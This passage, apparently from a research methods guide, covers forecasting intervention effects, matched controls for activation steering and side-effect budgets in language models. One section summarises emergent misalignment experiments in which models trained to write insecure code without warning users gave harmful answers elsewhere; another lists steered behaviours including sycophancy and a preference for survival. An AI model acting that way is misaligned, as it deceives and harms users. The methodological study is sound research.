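| Compute-equivalent gain | Fall in loss | Share of the total loss |
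|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0043 | 0.19% |
| 1.4 | 0.0149 | 0.66% |
| 2.0 | 0.0302 | 1.34% |

An error of 0.2% in the forecast loss is 0.0045, slightly more than the effect of a gain of 1.1, and an error of 1% is 0.0225, more than the effect of a gain of 1.4. If a team trains only the modified model and its loss is 0.0045 below the forecast for the unmodified one, the intervention may have saved 10% of the compute, or it may have done nothing and the forecast may have been 0.2% too high.

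The percentages look small because they are calculated from the total loss, which includes the floor. More compute can reduce only 0.45 of the 2.25 loss, and 0.0045 is 1% of that 0.45. The exact figures depend on the invented curve, but the same problem arises whenever the floor makes up most of the loss.

Forecasting both runs separately can make matters worse. If each forecast has an independent error of 0.0045, the typical error in the difference is

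√2 × 0.0045 = 0.0064

which is half as large again as the effect of a gain of 1.1. In practice, the two forecasts probably share much of their error, because both models use the same data and the same test text. Shared errors cancel in the subtraction. The team should therefore run its small experiments in pairs that differ only in the intervention, calculate the gain for each pair, and extend the gains to the target size. If it can, it should also train both versions of the target model. Chance differences between seeds remain, and a standard deviation of 0.008 would still hide an effect of 0.004 in a single pair of runs.

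The intervention may also make an earlier forecasting record less relevant. Dial writes that the two successful mixture-of-experts runs were a reason to keep the 535B model's design similar, since they would not have been evidence of stable training for a substantially different design. An intervention is also a departure from earlier runs, so Marin's success in forecasting ordinary runs shows that its method works for the recipe it used, but not that it will work equally well for a modified one.

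Changing the recipe during a run also makes a forecast harder to test. Marin forecast the 535B model's score on a standard benchmark from runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the team planned to keep improving the model during training and therefore offered the forecast as a lower bound on performance. That is reasonable when the aim is to train the best possible model, but it means that a much better result can't count against the scaling law. The improvements could also hide a forecast that was too optimistic. In the test of an explanation, both models have to follow the registered recipe to the end.

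Researchers also need to say whether a predicted gain is in theoretical efficiency or in practical efficiency on particular chips. Hall reports that the 129B model's recipe was 6.7 times as efficient as the Delphi recipe in theory, but 3.6 times as efficient in practice on the chips that Marin used. A prediction of "a gain of at least 5" would hold for the first figure but not the second.

### From a size curve to a predicted range

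Where possible, researchers should use their explanation of why the intervention works to predict how its effect changes with model size. If the problem wastes the same share of compute in every model, removing it should give the same gain at every size. If large models partly overcome the problem without the intervention, the gain should shrink as models grow, and the mediator in unmodified models should move towards its healthy level. Researchers can measure the mediator in models of every size, including the target, before they intervene on any of them.

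Suppose a team's explanation implies a shrinking gain, and pairs of small runs give the following results.

| Compute | Measured gain |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.42 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.37 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.31 |
| 10²¹ | 1.27 |

The team fits a straight line to the logarithm of the gain against the logarithm of compute. At 10²³ operations, the line gives a gain of 1.17. The 95% prediction interval is similar to the one in the third section, but it has an extra term for the distance from the data:

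predicted value ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here x is the logarithm of the target's compute, xᵢ are the logarithms for the small models, x̄ is their mean, n is the number of sizes and s measures the scatter around the line. With base-10 logarithms, x is 23 and x̄ is 19.5, so the last term is 12.25/5 = 2.45, nearly twice the sum of the other two. For these data, the predicted range is 1.14 to 1.21.

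If the team instead assumed a constant gain, it would average the four logarithms and treat the downward trend as noise. The centre would be 1.34 and the range 1.13 to 1.60, which is wide enough to contain the whole of the first range. A team could record this range as its prediction for a constant gain, find a gain of 1.15 and count the prediction as confirmed, although the shrinking curve predicts 1.15.

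A rehearsal can help the team choose between the two curves before it works on the target model. Fitted to only the first three sizes, the straight line, in which the gain shrinks with size, predicts a gain of 1.26 at 10²¹, and the constant curve predicts 1.37. The measured gain of 1.27 clearly favours the straight line. Marin does a similar check before its largest Delphi model, using runs at 10²¹ and 10²² that it leaves out of the fit. The interval doesn't account for a possible bend in the curve, because its formula assumes that the line stays straight. In this example the rehearsal covers a tenfold increase in compute and the real prediction a hundredfold one, so a pair of runs at 10²² would be a better use of the remaining budget than more runs at 10¹⁸.

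## Matched control interventions

A team can use a matched control to separate the effect of the part of the intervention that its explanation depends on from the effect any similar change would have had.

The team should therefore state its prediction as a contrast:

contrast = effect of the intervention − effect of the control

In the invented case, the team predicted that its intervention would close 80% of the gap, but it closed 35%. Suppose the team had also run a control at both sizes, with these results.

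| Share of the gap closed | Small models | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 80% | 35% |
| Control | 5% | 15% |
| Contrast | 75% | 20% |

The intervention achieved 44% of the predicted effect when compared with the unmodified model, but only 27% when compared with the control. A team that ran the control only in the small models would probably assume that its effect was 5% in the target model too, and put the contrast at 30%. A team that ran the control only in the target model would have to compare its 20% contrast with a prediction that still included the generic effect.

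The difference between the intervention's effect and the control's effect need not be noisier than the intervention's effect alone. The unmodified model's score cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the intervention's score minus the control's. But a team that intervenes through training needs a third run if it also wants to compare both with the unmodified model.

### A simple control in GPT-2

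*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* contains one of the simplest controls of this type. In the 124M version of GPT-2, the researchers traced the attention sink to a signal that marks the first position in the text and is extremely large in three coordinates of the model's activations. In the matrix that each attention head uses to compute its keys, they zeroed the three columns that read those coordinates. The average attention on the first token fell from 0.563 to 0.367. As a control, they zeroed three randomly chosen columns instead, and the average stayed at 0.563.

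Zeroing three arbitrary columns does not weaken the sink. But the control matches the intervention only in the number of columns. The three special coordinates are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean, so zeroing their columns removes far more of the signal than zeroing three ordinary ones. A stricter control would zero random columns until the keys had changed as much as they do under the intervention.

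### Matching rules for steering

Researchers who steer activations have several ways to match a control, and each stricter rule excludes explanations that the more lenient ones leave open.

The most lenient matching rule requires only that the control have the same length as the steering vector. The team draws a random direction, scales it to that length and adds it at the same place in the model. This tests whether any vector of that length would have the same effect.

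Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. A random direction may have little effect because it is nearly perpendicular to the directions the model uses. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) points out that a random direction can also push activations away from the region they normally occupy, and so disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the question. The study therefore added a control built from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into learned features. For each feature under test, the researchers applied the directions of 20 other features from the same layer, at the same positions and with the same size.

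A stricter control is to shuffle the labels. The team randomly reassigns the prompts used to compute the steering vector to the two contrasting sets and computes a new vector. Because the prompts and the method are the same, this control tests whether any vector computed from these prompts would produce the effect.

Random signs are stricter still. Prompts often come in pairs, such as two opposite answers to one question, and shuffling across the whole set breaks up the pairs and mixes in differences of topic. To avoid this, the team keeps each pair and swaps its two labels with a probability of one half. If dᵢ is the difference in activations within pair i, and there are n pairs, then

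steering vector = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n

control = (±d₁ ± d₂ ± … ± dₙ)/n

with each sign chosen at random. Some papers, including *How Far Can You Steer?*, call this label shuffling, so a team should specify which procedure it means.

The strictest rule is equal disturbance of unrelated outputs, which a team can combine with any of the others. The team adjusts the strength of the control until it changes the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

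KL = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Here p is the probability that the unmodified model gives a token, q is the probability after steering, and the sum covers all possible next tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and steering changes their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.230 − 0.139 = 0.09

A divergence of zero means steering changed nothing. For small steering coefficients, the divergence grows with the square of the coefficient. So if a random direction produces a quarter of the steering vector's divergence at equal length, it needs about twice the coefficient to match it.

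### SteerCheck and controls that resemble the target

*STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) combined several of these rules in a preregistered test of one steering vector. The vector was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong). On 128 questions with two possible answers, it raised the preferred answer's score relative to the other's by an average of 4.23 logits.

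Luo and colleagues used 960 control interventions: 320 random directions, 320 random directions within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most, and 320 random-sign vectors. Without using the sycophancy scores, they adjusted each control until its average KL divergence on unrelated prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11.

The last column of the table uses the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

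| Control | Effect exceeded by 5% of draws | Draws that beat the steering vector | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within the main dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The p-value, which estimates how often a control would do at least as well as the steering vector by chance, counts the steering vector as one more draw. For random signs it is

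(1 + 4)/(1 + 320) = 0.016

This is above the registered limit of 0.01. The vector's average effect therefore passed against the first two families and failed against the third.

Luo and colleagues then checked how closely the controls resembled the vector they were meant to test. A quarter of the random-sign vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it. The four that beat it had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93, so these supposedly random controls were close copies of it.

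A small example explains why. Suppose four pairs of prompts all give the same difference d. If the random signs are three pluses and one minus, the control is d/2, which points in exactly the same direction as the steering vector. Adjusting its strength then restores the full effect. Real pairs are not identical, but the more they have in common, the more often this happens. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosines is roughly

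A = typical size of a pair's difference along the steering vector / typical size of the whole difference

where both typical sizes are root mean squares. For this vector A was 0.61, and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the calculation, so collecting more prompts does not solve the problem. In 21 combinations of model, prompt set and layer, the standard deviation was between 0.44 and 0.92.

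This resemblance is easy to miss because about as many random-sign vectors point against the target as with it, so their effects cancel in the average. An average effect near zero, as reported in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore does not show how many of the controls were near copies. A team should also report the distribution of cosines, which can be computed from the stored activations alone.

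If a steering vector fails to beat near copies of itself, that is only weak evidence against it. The test is still valid under its assumption that swapping the two members of a pair would make no difference if the concept played no part. Luo and colleagues kept the registered verdict and reported the cosines beside it, which was better than discarding near copies after seeing which ones had beaten the vector.

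They also compared the effect of all 960 controls with their cosines.

| Average cosine with the steering vector | Share of the steering vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The effect depends on direction, since nearly opposite vectors reversed it. But vectors that only loosely resembled the target vector produced most of the target's effect. The results therefore support a claim about a broad range of directions, but don't show that this particular vector represents the concept. This comparison was not preregistered, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

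The overall verdict was mixed. The registered rule also required the steering vector to beat the controls on the questions where it worked worst, as measured by its seventh-lowest effect among the 128. That effect was −1.50, which failed against all three control families. Luo and colleagues do not know how large an effect this part of the test could have detected, so they treat the result as a failure to establish specificity rather than as evidence that there is none. Another vector, which made the model continue English text in French, passed the full set of tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

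In another experiment, Luo and colleagues found a problem that random directions could not reveal. They wrote two versions of each question, one with a user who was wrong and one with a user who was right, and tested two models with two scoring methods each. Steering raised the score for correcting wrong users in all four cases, but in three of them it lowered the score when the user was right. In those three cases, the vector seems to have made the model contradict users whether or not they were right. A control direction tests whether steering in other directions has the same effect. To test whether the effect is the intended one, researchers can add a second set of questions on which the explanation predicts no harm.

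### Random directions are not always neutral

In the SteerCheck experiment, ordinary random directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the steering vector's. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a random direction worked against the intended change. They steered OLMo-3.1-32B while it wrote stories, towards or away from social events such as new alliances and conflicts between characters. Their control was one random direction, perpendicular to the steering vector and of the same length. They generated 100 stories for each condition at each of six strengths.

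At the two highest strengths, the random direction reduced the share of social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The apparent effect of steering therefore depends on the baseline.

| Strength | Steering | Change compared with no steering | Change compared with the random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Towards social events | +17.1 points | +23.7 points |
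| 16 | Away from social events | −24.4 points | −17.8 points |
| 32 | Towards social events | +26.1 points | +33.9 points |
| 32 | Away from social events | −32.7 points | −24.9 points |

A team that had predicted a rise of at least 20 points at strength 16 would have passed when measured against this control and failed when measured against the unmodified model. Even a vector that did nothing would have beaten the control by 6.6 points. If the prediction is a rise, the intervention should have to beat both the control and the unmodified model.

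Jung and colleagues tested only one random direction, which they describe as a limited control, so nobody can tell whether a fall of 6.6 points is typical of random directions. The number of draws also limits how small the p-value can be. If none of B draws beats the steering vector, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.5 for one draw, 0.05 for 19 and 0.01 for 99. Comparing several families of controls requires more draws, because the usual correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of families. Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws in each of three families, so the corrected value could not fall below 3/101, or about 0.03. Their limit was 0.01, so they increased the number of draws to 320 per family.

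Many studies use far fewer random vectors. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compared its vector, which affects how often a model declines to answer, with random directions in a single generation run. The random directions produced no clear change, and the paper attributed the main effect to its vector's direction. This is reasonable evidence against a large generic effect, but one run can't measure a small one. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) subtracted the effect of length-matched random vectors and repeated the calculation with five of them. In the original answer format, the standardised effect ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06. Five draws can't give a p-value below 0.17, but they are enough to show that the estimate hardly depends on which random vector is used.

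The steering vector's exact opposite is another useful control because it has the same length. Reversing the vector in the SteerCheck experiment changed the effect from +4.23 to −3.90. In a pilot with Gemma-4-31B, by contrast, Jung and colleagues found that steering towards social events at strength 8 reduced their share by 11.7 points, and steering away from them reduced it by 13.9. The text had broken down in 22 and 29 of the 30 stories, respectively. An effect that keeps its sign when the vector is reversed is probably due to damage. None of the stories steered with a random direction of equal length broke down, so vectors of the same length can disturb the model by very different amounts.

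### Equal tokens, compute and tuning for training interventions

If a training intervention adds 500 steps on special data, the control should add 500 steps on ordinary text, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did when they tested bracket training. If the special data replaces ordinary text, the control should replace the same amount of ordinary text with something else. Otherwise, the two models will also differ in how much ordinary text they have seen.

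When a new component increases the compute used per training step, the comparison should account for the difference. The team can give the control the same extra compute by making the unmodified model slightly larger or by training it longer. Matching compute may then conflict with matching tokens. If the component adds 10% to the compute per step, for example, the modified model can train on about 9% fewer tokens than an unmodified model of the same size with the same total compute. The team should record which match will decide the result and run both if it has the resources.

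The control also needs as much tuning as the intervention. In the optimiser study by Wen and colleagues, a better learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. Even when tuning has no real benefit, whichever gets more trials is more likely to get a lucky run. If 20 settings are equally good and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.008, the best of 20 runs will have a loss about 0.015 below the average. In the invented model family of the previous section, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.4 lowered the loss by the same amount at 10²³ operations. The intervention and the control should therefore get the same number of trials over equally wide ranges of settings, and then one new run each with the chosen settings.

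### Placebo data in the emergent misalignment experiments

A placebo dataset differs from the real one only in the feature being tested. Betley and colleagues used two such datasets in their 2025 work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. They trained models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about the flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

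| Training data | User's request | Assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | An ordinary programming task | Code with security flaws and no warning |
| Secure code | The same task | Secure code |
| Educational code | A request for flawed code for a legitimate purpose | The same flawed code as in the insecure set |

The secure set tests whether training on any code would have the same effect. The educational set tests whether flawed code is enough without the apparent intent to deceive. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original experiments, which suggested that the effect depended on the apparent intent.

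Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, notes that the insecure and educational sets contain identical answers and that their prompts are similar in length and format. This is an unusually close match, but the training signal still differs. In a 32B model, Giordani found that examples from the two sets often produced unrelated or opposed gradients. A request for flawed code also raises the probability the model assigns to flawed code, so the educational examples may cause smaller updates. A team can check this by comparing the loss on the shared answers before training and measuring how far the parameters move during training.

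In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) again trained models on the same datasets, with identical settings for each, and tested them with two forms of prompt. On the standard questions, GPT-4.1 models trained on educational code gave almost no misaligned answers, as before. When the researchers put the same questions into a prompt that resembled the educational training data, with a remark about preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both prompts, so neither the new prompt nor training on code in general explains the rise. GPT-4o models trained on the educational code gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the new prompt.

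The educational control therefore looked inactive in GPT-4.1 partly because the original questions could not reveal its effect. A legitimate purpose suppresses the misalignment on ordinary questions but does not completely remove it. Teams should test the control and the intervention on the same prompts, including some that resemble each one's training data.

### When the control reproduces part of the effect

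A control may produce part of the effect because any similar change would, or because it still contains some of the ingredient it was supposed to lack. The random-sign vectors did contain some of it, and the educational dataset may have too, since its answers were the same flawed code. Subtracting the control's effect is appropriate if that effect is generic, but if it comes from the ingredient, subtracting it understates how much of the result the explanation accounts for.

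Measuring the mediator in the control can help to distinguish them. In the invented case, the intervention closed 35% of the gap and the control 15%. If the control left the mediator unchanged, the explanation can account for about 20 percentage points, provided that the generic and specific effects simply add up. Now suppose the control moved the mediator 40% as far as the intervention did. Let g be the generic effect, equal in both, and s the effect of the intervention's full change in the mediator. If behaviour changes in proportion to the mediator, then

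g + s = 35

g + 0.4s = 15

which gives s = 33 and g = 2. The explanation then accounts for nearly all of the observed effect, and the poor match had hidden most of it. The total of 35% is still far below the predicted 80%, so a leaky control can't rescue the original prediction.

The team should run this check in small models, where it can still replace a control that moves the mediator. If it finds the problem only in the target model, it should report the registered contrast first and the adjusted figure separately, because the adjustment depends on assumptions the team chose after seeing the result.

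Several controls that each remove a different ingredient are more informative than one. If the secure set had also produced 7.1% under the classroom prompt, the flaws in the code could not have been the cause. When a control reproduces the whole effect, the result doesn't support the explanation, even if the intervention is useful. This happened to the grammatical account of bracket training when a task without grammar helped about as much.

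## Setting a side-effect budget

A side-effect budget is the largest loss in other abilities that a team will accept, and the team sets it before intervening on the target model. It belongs in the prediction because an explanation based on a specific mechanism implies that abilities that don't use it will stay intact. If an intervention meant to repair recall also lowers scores in arithmetic and general knowledge, it has probably disturbed the model broadly, and a strong enough disturbance can change almost any behaviour.

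*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared function vectors with other directions of equal length. In a Llama model, the function vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.824, while no comparison direction exceeded 0.085. In a Qwen model, the function vector had an effect of 0.544, but three other constructed directions had larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665.

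### The non-inferiority rule

Medical researchers have a standard way to show that a loss is small. In a non-inferiority trial, they compare a new treatment, often a cheaper or gentler one, with an established treatment. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, explains that they fix a margin beforehand, the largest disadvantage they would accept, and then check whether the confidence interval rules out anything worse. For a large model, the unmodified model takes the place of the established treatment and the budget is the margin. The intervention passes if

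lower confidence bound of the change > −budget

for every protected ability, meaning every ability that the team has undertaken to leave intact. The change is the score with the intervention minus the score without it. The bound here is the lower end of a 90% confidence interval, which would lie above the true change in only about 5% of repetitions.

The invented results below show how the rule works with a budget of 1 point.

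| Measured change | 90% interval | Significant loss? | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.7 to +0.9 | No | Not shown |
| −0.6 | −0.9 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| +0.1 | −0.5 to +0.7 | No | Yes |
| −2.5 | −3.4 to −1.6 | Yes | No |

Researchers most often misinterpret the result in the top row. They find no significant loss and report that the intervention preserves the ability, even though the data are compatible with a loss of 1.7 points. In the next row, the loss is real but small enough to accept.

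Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, estimate that 76% to 85% of psychology articles that discussed a non-significant result misread it as showing no effect. Machine learning has a similar problem. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had a margin stated in advance. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models on individual benchmarks. In 71% of them, the data were insufficient either to detect a difference or to rule out one of 2 points or more.

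### How many test items a budget needs

The width of the interval depends on the number of questions and on the flip rate, the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that if there is no true change in accuracy, the variance of the measured change is the flip rate divided by the number of questions. Singh's formula for the number of questions follows from this:

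n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / budget²

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing an intervention whose true loss equals the budget to 5%. The 0.842 gives a harmless intervention an 80% chance of passing. (Singh offers the formula for showing that two models are equivalent in both directions, where the chance of success is really about 60%, but it is correct for a budget, which concerns only losses.)

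The median flip rate in Singh's collection was 12%. A budget of 1 point therefore needs

6.18 × 0.12 / 0.01² ≈ 7,420 questions

For MMLU, where the median flip rate was 14%, the figure is 8,656. Doubling the budget to 2 points cuts the pooled figure to 1,855, and a 3-point budget cuts it to 825.

These are minimum figures. If the intervention actually lowers the score by half a point, only half a point of a 1-point budget remains, and the team needs four times as many questions, about 29,700. Protecting several abilities also makes it harder for a harmless intervention to pass. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 51% chance of passing all three. Raising the chance of passing all three to 80% takes about 11,600 questions per test.

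Both models must answer the same questions, and the team must compare their answers question by question. Treating the two scores as independent would roughly quadruple the number of questions needed. The team should also measure its own flip rate, because Singh's figures come from compressed models, and a steered or retrained model may differ more from the original. Kübler and colleagues point out that rounding errors can flip answers even when a software change should have no effect, so it is worth running the unmodified model twice to count the flips that occur without any intervention.

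If the team intervenes through training, it also needs several seeds, because adding questions does not remove the variation between training runs. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image generators, used five seeds and took the average difference minus 2.776 standard errors as its lower bound.

### Budgets of 1, 3 and 5 points

*How Far Can You Steer?* used the non-inferiority rule to choose steering strengths for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It tested 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, steering each model towards and away from seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction, a preference for survival, a preference for immediate reward, and cooperation with other AI systems.

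For each behaviour, the study built steering vectors from one set of examples and used another to choose the layer. It tried four strengths in each direction. The protected abilities were measured by scores on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a description). The study kept the strength with the largest effect on behaviour among those whose lower bounds stayed within budget on all three benchmarks. If none qualified, it left the model unsteered.

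The study then froze these settings and tested them on new questions, 1,172 for ARC-Challenge and 1,500 for each of the others. A setting passed if the behaviour still changed in the intended direction and all three abilities again stayed within budget.

| Budget | Combinations with a usable setting | Settings that survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
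| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the 1-point budget, the effect on behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 settings, so nearly all the failures came from the protected abilities. Sample size probably explains many of them. If steering flips 10% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, the lower bound lies about 1.3 points below the measured change, and a completely harmless setting passes a 1-point budget on that one test only about a third of the time. According to the paper, the low survival rate may reflect wide intervals rather than real damage.

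The study also ran three matched controls at each of the 109 distinct settings, with 20 draws of each: random directions of the same length as the real vector, vectors built with randomly swapped labels, and random directions matched to the real vector by output disturbance. The controls' average effects were close to zero. The real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the random directions at 96% of settings, of the disturbance-matched directions at 84%, and of the label-swapped vectors at 72%. The last figure may be lowest because some label-swapped vectors closely resemble the real one, as Luo and colleagues found with their own label-swapped vectors.

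Two tests that were not used to choose the settings showed losses that measurements of the protected abilities had missed. At the settings chosen under the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%, and the loss increased more at higher relative strengths.

The GSM8K result also illustrates the misreading described above. In 42 of the 56 combinations, the confidence interval included zero, so a researcher looking at any one of them would have found no significant loss. But the study used only 64 GSM8K questions, which, with a flip rate of 12%, is enough to check a budget of about 11 points.

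Some damage appeared only when the models wrote full answers, so a multiple-choice test can't detect it. When the study steered Llama 3.1 away from refusing requests, 7 of 24 answers were still unfinished after 4,096 tokens.

The study did not test whether anything transfers between model sizes. Its four models are about the same size, and the vectors were built and the settings chosen separately for each.

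### Choosing the protected abilities

The explanation should determine which abilities a team protects. For instance, if a team switches off the attention head that Guo and colleagues found to be active only on code, the main prediction should cover performance on code, and the protected abilities should include performance on Wikipedia text.

The list also needs abilities that are easy to damage. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the size of a side effect depends mainly on the behaviour affected, rather than the one steered. A team can therefore look for fragile abilities by applying a few unrelated interventions to a small model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that MMLU was the most sensitive of three benchmarks in a 70B Llama model. One steering method kept the MMLU score within about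 3 points of the original, while another lowered it by 16 points when used to make the model more honest.

One sensitive test is not enough, because models differ in what they lose. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, MMLU often limited the strength for Llama 3.1, while HellaSwag frequently did for the other three models. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods of changing a model's behaviour on eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to misuse, and found that the methods' ranking changed from one measure to another. An average over all eleven could hide a serious loss on one of them, so the non-inferiority rule applies to each ability separately.

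The test prompts should also include some unlike those used to build the intervention. Yang and colleagues steered a 2B model with the difference between average activations, the common method described in the first section. The intended effect was almost the same in English (0.314) as in four other languages (0.309). But steering made answers address the instruction less well, by 0.27 on a two-point scale in English and by 0.61 in the other languages. Testing only in English would have missed more than half of the loss in the other languages.

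### Choosing the size of the budget

For practical use, the budget is the largest loss that users would accept in return for the benefit. Axelsson recommends judging losses by the same standard as gains, so a team that would announce a 1-point benchmark gain as progress can't dismiss a 1-point loss as negligible.

In drug trials, researchers commonly set the margin at no more than half of the established treatment's proven advantage over a placebo. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* adapted this rule by setting the margin at half of a comparison method's gain or twice the standard error of the original model's score, whichever was larger. The standard-error minimum prevents a margin too narrow to test, but it also gives the noisiest measure the most generous margin. Adding test questions is usually a better solution.

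When an intervention is meant to test an explanation, the budget should be small enough to rule out general damage as the cause of the effect. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives a similar example from physiology, in which a drug halves the force of a muscle and acidification might be the reason. Earlier work suggests that halving the force would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, so a measured change that is reliably within 0.1 units rules out acidification as a sufficient explanation.

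In the invented case, the team predicted a rise of 16 points. Suppose that random disturbances in small models can also raise the score by 16 points, while lowering general knowledge by 6 points. If the gain is proportional to the loss and the same ratio holds in the target model, a loss of less than 2 points means that general disturbance can explain at most about 5 of the 16 points. A budget of 6 points would be too loose, because general disturbance could then explain the entire rise.

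Small losses also add up. If a team makes three changes in turn, and each lowers the score by 0.9 points from the previous version, every change can pass a 1-point budget while the model loses 2.7 points in total. Axelsson describes the same drift in medicine, where each new treatment becomes the standard for the next. The team should always compare each new version with the original model.

### Whether a small model's budget suits a large one

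A budget set in percentage points can become stricter or looser as models improve. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic steering method on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and compared it with asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt.

| MMLU questions | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with prompting | 66.2% | 86.9% |
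| Accuracy with steering | 46.3% | 73.4% |
| Loss of accuracy | 19.9 points | 13.5 points |
| Wrong answers, steering relative to prompting | 1.6 times as many | 2.0 times as many |

The large model lost fewer points of accuracy, but its number of wrong answers doubled. Its coherence fell by 1.06 points on a scale up to 5, compared with 2.38 for the small model. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more robust, but for accuracy that depends on whether the damage is measured in points lost or in the proportional increase in wrong answers. The two models also come from different Llama releases, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

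Other evidence is also mixed on whether larger models suffer fewer side effects. *Angular Steering* (2025) attributes some losses to interference between features, and describes smaller models as more susceptible to it. But *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering had less effect in larger models, so a team that steers them more strongly to compensate may also cause more side effects.

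The team should therefore measure side effects in small models of several sizes, at the same relative strength, to predict the loss in the target model. It sets the budget separately, by deciding how much loss is acceptable in the target model. If that model is much more accurate than the small ones, the team can set the budget as a relative increase in wrong answers. A 5% increase allows a loss of 2 points at 60% accuracy but only 0.5 points at 90%. Checking a 0.5-point budget would take about 29,700 questions at a flip rate of 12%, so a team with fewer questions has to accept a larger budget and report it.

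### Abilities missing from the list

No list of protected abilities can cover everything a language model does, as the GSM8K result shows. A longer list helps only a little, because it still has gaps and each added test gives a harmless intervention another chance to fail.

A team can partly answer this objection by also limiting how much the model's output changes on ordinary, unrelated text. Accuracy alone can hide such changes. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of answers changed from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right.

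The output-change measure could be the KL divergence from the previous section, but total variation is easier to interpret:

total variation = ½ × Σ |p − q|

Here p and q are again the next-token probabilities before and after the intervention. In the previous section's two-token example, total variation is 0.2.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured total variation in 802 altered copies of 19 models. Averaged over a text, it was close to the share of positions at which the model's most likely next token changed, with a median ratio of 1.05. A limit of 0.02 on average total variation would therefore allow the top choice to change at about 2% of positions. The same KL divergence could come with up to four times as many changes in one combination of model and text as in another, so a KL limit set on a small model may not suit a large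 one. Felicio tested compression, pruning, layer removal and random noise, but not steering, so a steering team should check the ratio on its own model.

Total variation measures change, whether for better or worse. A high average suggests that the intervention has disturbed the model broadly, even if no test score has fallen. A low average suggests little change on text like the sample, but it can hide severe damage to a rare ability. If 1% of the tokens involve arithmetic and the intervention changes the top choice at every one of them, the average can still be about 0.01 or lower.

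For this reason the team also needs a reserve of tests that it doesn't see until the intervention is final. *How Far Can You Steer?* used GSM8K and the Wikipedia text in this way, except that the researcher knew which tests they were. Ideally, someone outside the team chooses the reserve tests and keeps them secret, so that nobody can adjust the intervention to pass them. The budget for these tests can be larger than the one for the protected abilities, but each test needs enough questions for its budget. A test with 825 questions and a 3-point budget is much more informative than one with 64 questions and no budget.

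If the outsider draws the reserve at random from a large pool of tests, the results also give some information about the tests that nobody ran. If 10 tests show no loss beyond the budget, up to 26% of the pool could still show such a loss, at 95% confidence. With 30 tests, that limit falls to about 10%.

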